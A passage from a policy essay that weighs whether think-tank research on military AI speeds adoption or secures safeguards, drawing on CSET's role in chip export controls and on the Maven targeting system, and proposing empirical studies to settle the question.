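The restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are trade policy, not military adoption. They are relevant here because they show how much a think tank's ideas can influence policy, and because officials wanted them partly to hold back the PLA.

The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called CSET and the commission the "two most influential" institutions outside government on this question. At CSET, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan co-wrote reports urging the US and its allies to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. The commission recommended controls in its 2021 report. By then all three CSET researchers had joined the Biden administration, along with Jason Matheny and Chris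 McGuire, who had led the commission's research.

According to Chivvis's (2026) history of the administration's China strategy, the technology staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates security policy for the president, had an approved strategy by the summer of 2021 and a plan for the first controls by the end of that year. Treasury officials objected because they expected China to catch up whatever the US did, and thought it better to keep China dependent on American technology than to push it into building its own.

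The outside research gave the NSC an answer. CSET and the commission had found that China would struggle to make its own advanced chips, because it lacked the expertise to build the necessary machines, which relied on American technology. President Biden sided with the NSC. This evidence of influence is more specific than most, because the finding directly addressed the point that officials were arguing about.

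But other causes pushed in the same direction. The first Trump administration had already restricted sales to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC, and in 2020 it began using a rule that covers goods made abroad with American parts or know-how. McGuire told The Wire China that this had shown the legal tools existed. The Pentagon worried that the PLA was catching up. Before Biden took office, his future officials were told to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment. Then Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, and China responded by firing missiles into the surrounding sea. One official told Chivvis that this "enabled us to pull the trigger".

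The US would probably have imposed some controls without CSET, but they might have come later, covered less equipment or left more gaps for foreign suppliers. If so, the research mattered, though less than one might think from a list of CSET's alumni in the White House.

It is unclear whether this reduced the risk of catastrophe. The US had previously aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in chips. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, announced that it would seek "as large of a lead as possible". China retaliated by restricting exports of minerals that the US needs. In 2019, Open Philanthropy's worries about CSET included premature regulation of AI, but not a cycle of retaliation with China.

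The policy has also proved less secure than its authors hoped. In August 2025 the second Trump administration dropped its own ban on selling China a less powerful Nvidia chip, the H20, in return for 15% of the sales. Officials told The Wire China that controls had become something to bargain with in trade talks, and that the NSC had lost much of its technical expertise. Influence that depends on former colleagues in government can disappear when they leave.

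### What a move into government shows

Staff moves are easy to document but hard to interpret. Matheny went from running CSET to overseeing technology policy for both the NSC and the White House science office. He had also run the intelligence community's research agency, so he would have been a strong candidate even if CSET had never existed. A president's team also tends to hire people who already agree with it, so the number of CSET alumni in Biden's White House may show that his team already wanted what CSET had recommended.

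Time at a think tank can still change what someone does in office. Chhabra arrived with detailed proposals and with colleagues who knew the supply chain as well as he did. A former Commerce Department official told The Wire China that he "knew exactly what he was doing the day he got in". Another candidate might have needed a year to be as well prepared, and China could have bought far more equipment in that time.

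Somebody would have filled each job anyway. To estimate what CSET changed by training Chhabra, we would need to compare him with whoever would have been hired instead, who may have been more or less hawkish. The same uncertainty applies to Michael Horowitz's move to the Pentagon after his work with CNAS.

### Would someone else have given the same advice?

A researcher's effect is the difference between the advice the department received and the advice it would have received otherwise. Suppose a think tank tells the Army to buy a targeting program quickly and to test it in fog. If a contractor would have persuaded the Army to buy the program just as soon, the think tank is responsible only for the test. People call researchers replaceable when someone else would have had the same effect.

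Advice on adopting AI faster is usually easier to replace than advice on caution, because companies and commanders already push for faster adoption. Companies that sell testing may profit from caution, but a vendor will rarely pay for a study of why the military should delay using its system. On this reasoning, if all the outside researchers stopped, the department would lose more advice about caution than about speed.

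This only partly supports the defenders. A vendor's claim that its software is ready invites suspicion that the same claim from a university centre doesn't, so an official who wants money from Congress can quote the centre. A think tank can therefore have an effect even when its advice contains nothing new, because it makes someone else's advice more believable. Its report also doesn't replace the vendor's advice. The official may read both, find that they agree about speed, and skip the think tank's pages on testing, which the vendor's advice doesn't cover.

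### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows how influence, replaceability and the durability of safeguards fit together. Suppose a study hastens adoption with probability *a*, and the earlier adoption adds an amount *h* to the risk of catastrophe. With probability *b*, the study also secures a safeguard. The safeguard lasts with probability *r*, and if it lasts, it removes an amount *g* from the risk. The study is net harmful if:

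*a* × *h* > *b* × *r* × *g*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *a* is 0.05, *b* is 0.02 and *r* is 0.5. The expected harm is 0.05 × *h*, and the expected benefit is 0.01 × *g*. For the study to do more good than harm, the safeguard must avert more than five times as much risk as the earlier adoption adds. If the safeguard is more likely to last, with *r* at 0.9, it must avert only more than about 2.8 times as much.

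Both *a* and *b* shrink if others would have had some of the same effect without the study. Suppose vendors would have produced 80% of its effect on adoption anyway, and other people would have produced 20% of its effect on safeguards. The study's contribution to *a* then falls from 0.05 to 0.01, and to *b* from 0.02 to 0.016. Even with *r* at 0.5, the safeguard now has to avert only 1.25 times as much risk as the earlier adoption adds.

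| Invented case | *a* | *b* | *r* | The safeguard must avert more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 5 × *h* |
| Safeguard more likely to last | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 2.8 × *h* |
| Vendors would have given most of the adoption advice | 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.5 | 1.25 × *h* |
| Study says almost nothing about safeguards | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 50 × *h* |
| Study is mainly about testing | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.4 × *h* |

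Dividing *a* and *b* by the same number changes none of the results in the last column. Defenders therefore can't answer the critics just by saying that reports have little effect, because a smaller effect makes a harmful study less harmful but doesn't make it good. A small effect does matter to donors, who may be paying for something that hardly changes the risk.

The calculation can also represent the claim that officials listen more to warnings from people who have given them useful advice. Suppose a study on adoption secures no safeguard itself but raises the chance that the institute's next paper will secure one from 2% to 3%. Only the extra percentage point counts in the first study's favour, so with *r* at 0.5 the safeguard must avert more than 10 times *h*. If the study doubled the chance to 4%, the figure would return to five times *h*. The argument therefore depends on officials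 listening much more closely to people who have helped them before.

The model leaves out a lot. Earlier adoption sometimes reduces risk, making *h* negative, for instance when new software dismisses false alarms better than the old system. A safeguard can also lead commanders to use a system more, which reduces *g*. And *h* has to include rivals' responses, for which there is the least evidence.

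### Faster targeting at the 18th Airborne Corps

Judged one report at a time, advice on adoption looks like the riskiest of the four kinds of research, because it often includes few safeguards that could offset any harm. A good example is *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which describes how the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice, developed a targeting program called the Maven Smart System. CSET describes the work as a joint project with the Corps.

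The program gathers images and other data from satellites and sensors, highlights possible targets for soldiers to examine, and sends strike requests through the chain of command. The Corps improved it in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, some of which ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Developers worked in 90-day cycles and sat beside the soldiers who used their software. About 20 people eventually matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting team with more than 2,000 staff.

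Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to hit or dismiss. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Probasco describes the goal as "high-quality" decisions but doesn't examine how that speed would affect their quality.

The safeguards are mostly in a footnote, which names the directive on autonomous weapons and a 2021 memorandum on responsible AI. In the story itself, the programme also hired a company to test the software continuously, and soldiers switched off algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had dropped. But the main recommendations are about adopting AI faster: leaders who clear away bureaucratic obstacles, flexible contracts, engineers who work alongside the troops, and a shared library of software that has already been checked. An officer who followed this advice would get AI into use sooner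 but would learn little about when to refuse it.

The study can't have sped up the Corps's work, which had been under way for years. At most it encouraged other units to copy the Corps. Probasco writes that many of the lessons repeat what the department "should already know", and earlier studies of successful military projects had reached similar conclusions. In 2022 the department's inspector general had recommended that the programme write down its methods so that others could learn from them. Without the study, someone inside the department would probably have written a similar guide, though it might have been less readable and harder for outsiders to find.

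Later events fit the study's advice but don't show that anyone took it. Probasco had called the system's long-term future unclear and wanted the department to commit to such projects. CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) notes that by April 2026 the Pentagon had made the system a formal programme of record, with a more settled place in the budget. A reporter asked Probasco to comment on the decision, but that doesn't show she helped cause it. MilitarySpot's *Developing Cutting Edge Tech With Frontline Innovators* reports that a defence official had also praised the Corps's work at a CSET event. This shows that CSET had access to officials, but not what it achieved with that access.

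The study's positive findings also call for caution, because Probasco set out to learn what had made the project succeed and mainly interviewed people who had worked on it. The Corps's deputy commander gave the system only a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*. A unit that copied the Corps after reading only the study might expect too much of the software.

If this study was harmful, the harm was probably small, because much of its advice was available elsewhere. The study could easily have been more useful to other units if it had included a chapter on the algorithms that soldiers had switched off, explaining how they noticed the fault and how long it took. Units would have found that information hard to get from a vendor.

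### Reports that mix speed and caution

CSET's 2025 report *AI for Military Decision-Making*, by Probasco, Helen Toner and two colleagues, covers the same sort of software but gives much more space to its dangers. It explains how AI could help commanders understand a situation and decide faster. It also warns that a system can mislead them if they use it for a task it wasn't built for, if its data are poor, or if they trust it too readily. It asks armed forces to define what each system is for and to train the people who use it.

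This report is more likely to reduce risk than the Corps study, since a commander who accepts its whole argument would also have to accept some limits. But officials can quote only the passages about faster decisions and leave the training for later, and since January 2026 the department has rewarded them for doing so. Authors can partly prevent this by making recommendations conditional, such as advising units to adopt a program only after its operators have practised spotting its mistakes. An official could still ignore the condition, but could not then cite the report as support.

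CSET's survey of AI professionals is harder to classify. In CSET's summary, respondents expressed "positive and neutral views" about working with the department. This finding isn't a recommendation to field anything, but it could help adoption by encouraging recruiters to approach people they had assumed would refuse, and by making defence work seem more normal within the industry.

Whether that is dangerous depends on whether the recruits test AI or leave alignment research for secret weapons work. The survey can't determine which happens, so the advice given with it matters more than the finding.

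Analysis of rivals has the widest range of possible effects. CSET's work on chips helped change relations between the US and China, which no study of the Corps could do. Research on rivals can also calm officials. In one testimony that Sempere reviewed, the witness argued that China was "not poised to overtake" the US in AI, but even this witness recommended ways to preserve American dominance.

Research like this is riskiest when it goes beyond describing a rival and recommends that the US move faster. The description may be hard to replace, because few people can read thousands of Chinese contract notices. But plenty of people in Washington will recommend going faster whenever they hear that China is, so a think tank could publish the evidence without that recommendation and the department would lose very little.

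### Tests and limits

Assurance research looks safer than advice on adoption because it has a fair chance of producing a safeguard, and fewer others would do it if think tanks stopped. Vendors, for example, had little reason to point out the gaps in testing that CNAS described in *Safe and Effective*. Risk compensation can still cancel some of the benefit.

The defence act for fiscal year 2026 slightly improved the prospects for research on testing AI. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the act set up an AI Futures Steering Committee, through which senior officials are to make policy on evaluating AI. Testers who want better methods can also cite Section 1533 of the act, which Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board has no power to waive. Neither provision guarantees that a dangerous system will fail its tests, or that the department will not use a system that fails.

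Research on restraint adds the least to adoption. For example, Horowitz and Scharre's 2021 CNAS study proposed a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, which would not help the department buy AI sooner. Biden and Xi made a statement on the subject in 2024, which Chivvis calls "a modest victory for strategic stability". CNAS may have had no part in it, but if *a* in the calculation is close to zero, even a 1% chance that the study contributed to something useful makes it worth having done, ignoring its cost.

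Restraint work can also do harm by making officials less willing to listen. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks, produced *Slaughterbots*, a video about swarms of killer drones, as part of its push for a ban on autonomous weapons. The video reached a million views on YouTube, but Sempere quotes Seth Baum, another researcher on catastrophic risk, who said in 2018 that many important people in international security had received it poorly and that its makers then had more trouble reaching them. When Sempere wrote three years later, a ban still did not seem to be coming. The CNAS study made quieter proposals in language that officials use, and one of its authors was running the relevant Pentagon office within two years.

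## Which studies could settle the question?

Researchers could replace some of the invented numbers in the illustrative calculation with measurements. They could track recommendations through government to see how often a study speeds adoption or secures a safeguard. Accident and waiver records would show how long safeguards last and how much danger they remove. The harm from earlier adoption is harder to measure, because it includes China's reaction as well as American accidents.

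Critics and defenders of this research should write down what they expect before each study starts. Otherwise, if a study finds no Chinese reaction, critics can say that China hid it, and if a study finds that a safeguard was abandoned, defenders can say that things would have been worse without the research.

### Following a recommendation to a decision

Process tracing means following one case step by step and looking for evidence that fits one explanation better than its rivals. To trace the effect of a think tank's recommendation, a researcher would read successive drafts and meeting records and interview the people who made the decision. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests, which differ in whether passing them is necessary or sufficient to accept an explanation.

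Suppose a think tank recommends that the department record near misses with AI weapons, and Congress later passes a clause requiring it. The tests might look like this:

| Test | Evidence to look for | If researchers find it | If they find it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The think tank briefed the staff who wrote the clause | Influence is slightly more likely | Influence is slightly less likely |
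| Hoop | The staff could have known of the recommendation before they wrote the clause | Influence is still possible | The report did not influence the clause |
| Smoking gun | An early draft copies an unusual phrase from the report | The report influenced the clause | Influence is somewhat less likely |
| Doubly decisive | A complete editing record names the report as the clause's only source | The report was the source, and rival explanations fail | The report was not the source |

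A copied phrase is weak evidence if a vendor was using it too, and Collier warns against treating the four categories rigidly. Later work on the method uses probabilities instead. Suppose we start with a 20% chance that the report influenced the clause, and we expect to find the phrase 60% of the time if it did and 5% of the time if it didn't. Finding the phrase then raises the chance to 75%, and not finding it lowers the chance to about 10%.

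Two explanations can both be true. For example, Apollo Research's memorandum on testing may have improved the details of work that the White House had already requested.

Close study of defence decisions may well make policy researchers look less influential. DeLeon (1985), in *The influence of analysis on U.S. defense policy*, re-examined several decisions that seemed to follow from analysis and concluded that analysis had influenced them much less than people first thought. President Reagan acknowledged the help of High Frontier, a group that campaigned for missile defences in space. But he also drew on the expertise of the wider defence establishment, according to E-International Relations' *Rethinking the Role and Influence of U.S. Defense and Foreign Policy Think*. His thanks would therefore pass only a straw-in-the-wind test, meaning that they slightly support the claim that High Frontier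 influenced him but don't confirm it.

On Think Tanks' *Not influential but useful* argues that when a think tank seems to have influenced a decision, political conditions are the more likely cause. The two are difficult to separate because ideas are hard to measure and often occur alongside other plausible causes of a decision (Jacobs 2013).

A study of policy research's influence could begin with several hundred recommendations, some for faster adoption of AI and some for safeguards, chosen before anyone checked what became of them. This would be better than the usual approach of starting with a success and working backwards. Software could compare the recommendations' wording with later directives and laws. Researchers would then trace by hand the closest matches and a random selection of the others, since officials can use an idea without copying its wording. The list has to be long because,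 if 5% of recommendations change a decision, a sample of 20 has more than a one in three chance of containing no successes.

A study could trace researchers' recommendations through successive drafts of laws and policies on military AI. If critics are right, recommendations to adopt AI faster should succeed more often than cautious ones, which should disappear between the first draft and the last. If defenders are right, officials should have chosen speed before reading the research, and safeguards should have entered the drafts because researchers proposed them. The main confounder is that officials invite advice from people who already agree with them. The study would also have to check whether others proposed the same thing, because a law that changed after a recommendation might have changed without it.

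People's memories also change once they know how a decision turned out. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) reduced this problem by following North Carolina's AI plan before, during and after its release. Its 30- to 45-minute interviews revealed limits on officials' decisions that the documents rarely recorded. The same approach would suit the revision of Directive 3000.09 that President Trump ordered in June 2026, though defence officials are harder to reach and some drafts may stay secret.

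### Measuring China's reaction to American announcements

According to an article on China-US Focus, a site about relations between the two countries, each side often sees the other's new military AI as pressure and devotes "equivalent or greater resources to catching up". An event study would test this claim by looking for a change soon after a known date. Researchers could extend CSET's collection of PLA purchasing requests beyond 2024 and compare the months before and after the department's January 2026 strategy.

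That comparison would be weak on its own. China's new five-year plan also began in 2026, so PLA offices may have had new budgets and priorities. New commercial models cause a more general problem, because both armed forces want them. Defense Secretary Hegseth's order to field new models within 30 days of release makes this worse, because American deployments will now closely follow releases, and a rise in Chinese purchases could be a response to either. Kai Quek, a political scientist listed on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, similarly argues that the effect of a signal between states is hard to isolate, because other information almost always arrives with the signal or before it.

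Chinese police forces might provide a comparison group. They buy image-recognition software too, and can use the same new models, but an American targeting program doesn't threaten them. Suppose that after an American announcement the PLA's requests for such software rise from 100 to 150 a quarter, while police requests rise from 100 to 130. The estimated reaction is:

(150 − 100) − (130 − 100) = 20 extra requests a quarter

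This is correct only if the two kinds of request would otherwise have grown by the same amount. Police budgets also depend on domestic politics, so researchers should make a second comparison with PLA requests for software that the announcement didn't cover. They should repeat the test for other events, such as the Pentagon's decision in April 2026 to make the Maven Smart System a formal programme, and for dates without such an event.

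If critics are right, the PLA's requests should grow faster than the police's after American announcements, with shorter deadlines or fewer demands for testing. If defenders are right, requests from both should grow after new models come out, whatever the department announces.

The study should also include cases where the US held back. The National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that favours missile defence, argues that rivals arm even then (NIPP 2021). It cites a Soviet general who said that the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences freed Moscow to concentrate on missiles with several warheads. The US was fitting several warheads to its own missiles at the time, so the case doesn't show how Moscow would have responded to wider restraint. But if PLA purchases grew as much after American cancellations as after deployments, critics would have to give up much of their argument.

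Private documents would be better evidence than purchases. *The Damocles Delusion* analysed the text of all available Cold War documents in the official collection of American diplomatic records. It found that American officials saw the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong as more threatening when they saw America as more powerful. If that is still true, it counts against the hope that a lead makes governments calmer. China publishes no comparable record of its recent military decisions.

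The PLA's purchasing requests contain little information about how carefully it tests what it buys, and it could also stop publishing them. Inspectors enforcing a Cold War missile treaty could measure neutrons to tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked identical, but Fujimoto and Benz point out that there is no equivalent measurement for AI.

### Survey experiments

An experiment can avoid the problem of common causes by giving randomly chosen people different information. *AI on the Battlefield?* surveyed 2,500 Americans and found that people who learned that rivals or allies were already developing lethal autonomous weapons became more willing to support such weapons. An ally's weapons are not much of a threat, so fear may not be the whole explanation. People may also see a weapon as more normal once others have it. Competition from other countries did not affect support for international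 limits, which suggests that the public could favour both arming and negotiating.

A Gallup poll found a similar pattern. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. If other nations had developed them first, 53% would be in favour and 32% against. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), the poll surveyed 3,128 adults, and the share who strongly supported the weapons rose by 13 points to 25%. But the poll compared answers to two questions, and the wording of the second may have encouraged some people to change their answers. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which wants the US to compete harder.

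Researchers can survey people in China too. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 1,000 people about military AI in each of nine countries, including China and the US. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the US, Brazil, Germany and China that varied the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about the risk had similar effects in all four countries, while the type of enemy had no significant effect. This doesn't contradict the American results, because the experiment didn't vary whether the enemy had the weapon.

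Quek and his colleagues ran parallel experiments in the US and China and found that both publics showed thinking typical of a security dilemma. In surveys in early 2020 and mid-2023, reminding people of trade ties, nuclear weapons or the difference between offensive and defensive arms did not easily reduce their sense of threat. In another study, asking people to consider the other side's perspective sometimes backfired.

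Members of the public don't decide what an army buys, so an experiment with officials would be more useful. Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, reports on a project to survey policymakers, military planners and technical experts about AI, including the chance of losing control of it. Researchers could give similar participants different briefings on the PLA, some calling the competition a race and others describing the PLA's technical obstacles. They would then ask each participant how many weeks of testing an American system needed before troops used it.

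Critics should expect the word "race" to reduce the number of weeks, and defenders should expect accurate information about the PLA's obstacles to increase it. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* called for this kind of research on how factual information about both countries' AI affects the public. However, officials face no consequences for the number they choose in a survey, and researchers probably couldn't survey serving PLA officers.

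Experiments could also measure risk compensation. Sukin randomly varied the expected civilian deaths, effectiveness and type of weapon in imaginary military strikes, and found that expected deaths had the strongest effect on Americans' support for the strikes. Researchers could present officers with targeting systems that have different error rates and ask how often they would use each one. If halving the error rate more than doubled the intended use, better testing could lead to more accidents.

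### Counting accidents, waivers and failed tests

The most direct evidence on safety would come from comparing systems that had to pass certain tests with similar systems that did not have to. Researchers would need to know about accidents, near misses and failed tests in both groups, and how often troops used each system. The January 2026 strategy requires officials to track use but not failures.

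Defenders of this research should expect the tested systems to have fewer accidents in total. Critics who expect risk compensation should expect fewer accidents per use, but enough extra use that the total doesn't fall.

Simply comparing programmes that test more with those that test less could make testing look harmful, because officials usually test the most dangerous systems hardest and programmes with more testers find and record more faults. The Barrier Removal Board meets monthly, so similar programmes may have the same requirement waived at different times. Researchers could make a fairer comparison by checking whether a programme's record got worse after its waiver, relative to similar programmes that still had to meet the requirement.

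Serious accidents may be too rare for such a study. Suppose a tested system has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year and an untested one has a 2% chance. Researchers would need about 2,350 system-years in each group, such as 470 systems used for five years, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If near misses were 20 times as common as accidents, about 120 system-years in each group would be enough. The near-miss repository proposed in the Senate's draft defence bill could therefore give useful results years sooner than a count of accidents.

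The department has good reasons to keep some of these records classified. A report on how to fool a targeting program would help an enemy, as might the times and places of the program's failures. Totals reveal much less, so Congress could require the department to publish yearly counts of AI systems in use, waivers, failed tests and serious incidents, with the details in a classified annex. The Air Force already publishes its rate of serious aircraft accidents per 100,000 flying hours. The department's inspector general could check a sample of the classified files and say publicly whether the totals were right.

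Even complete records would show only whether a safeguard worked. Researchers would still need process tracing to find out who had secured it.

### Asking forecasters

Structured forecasting could combine these separate findings. A panel would estimate the chance that a military AI system accidentally kills more than ten American or allied troops by the end of 2029, both if Congress writes Directive 3000.09 into law by the end of 2027 and if it doesn't. To assess the research itself, the panel could estimate how many serious incidents would occur if donors doubled their funding for assurance research, and how many if they stopped it. Defenders of the research should expect the panel to predict fewer incidents with more funding, and critics should expect it to predict no change or more incidents.

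Two such forecasts can differ for reasons other than the effect of the law or the funding. Congress might act because accidents were becoming more common, so a good forecaster could predict higher risk if the law passed, even if the law itself reduced risk. A donor with more good proposals than money could avoid this problem by choosing among them at random. Forecasters could then estimate what would happen with and without each grant, and the donor could later check the results. A panel would also need members from outside the institutes and their funders, since many of the best-informed people have a stake in the answer.

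Forecasts work best when people can soon find out who was right. Suppose one expert thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year and another thinks it is 0.1%. A century without a catastrophe would have a 37% chance under the first estimate and a 90% chance under the second, so even a century of evidence would shift the odds between them by a factor of only about 2.5.

Smaller questions may help. Kempkey and colleagues divide the risk that a minor war becomes a war between great powers into parts:

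risk = rate of minor wars × share that draw in great powers on opposing sides × share of those that escalate × share that nobody calms down

Forecasters could answer questions about each part and check some of their answers within a few years. But Kempkey and colleagues estimated only whether each part was likely to rise or fall, not by how much. They didn't attempt even this kind of breakdown for loss of control, because they thought it would give a false impression of precision.

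### Which studies should come first?

The ranking below is a judgement about how much a clear result from each study should change an undecided reader's view. The times and costs are rough estimates.

| Rank | Study | How far it should move an undecided person | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accident, waiver and test records | A long way on whether safeguards work | Moderate, but the government must release the data | 3–5 years |
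| 2 | Process tracing of several hundred recommendations | A long way on what the research changes | Moderate, for a small team | 1–2 years |
| 3 | Event study of the PLA | Some way on whether China speeds up, less on whether it becomes careless | Moderate, for a team that reads Chinese | 1–2 years |
| 4 | Survey experiments with officials | A little | Low | Less than a year |
| 5 | Conditional forecasts | A little | Low | Months to collect, years to check |

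China's reaction matters more to the dispute than its rank in the table suggests. The event study of that reaction ranks third because its result would probably be ambiguous, and even a clear result would not show how large the reaction was. Surveys and forecasts are cheap enough to run anyway, and could help researchers decide what to look for in the larger studies.

Process tracing should probably come first, because it doesn't depend on Congress and officials' memories fade. A single institute is a manageable subject. Simpson's thesis, *Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments*, examines one think tank's influence on the movement to transform the US military. If a broad study found that recommendations for speed changed decisions ten times as often as recommendations for safeguards, that would be strong evidence against the defenders of this research.

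### What no study can settle

People can agree on how likely each catastrophe is and still disagree about which is worst. Suppose researchers learned that their work had lowered the chance of a major war by 5 in 10,000 and raised the chance of losing control of AI by 1 in 10,000. The total chance of catastrophe would have fallen, but someone who thought a permanent loss of control more than five times as bad as a major war would still consider the work harmful. Misuse makes the comparison harder, because a hacking model that deters a foreign attack could also be stolen and used against hospitals.

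Some of the probabilities will also remain impossible to determine. Deterrence "succeeds when nothing happens", according to a history of nuclear strategy quoted by Fujimoto and Benz. If the US and China avoid a war over the next 20 years, defenders and critics could still disagree about whether American strength or luck was the reason.
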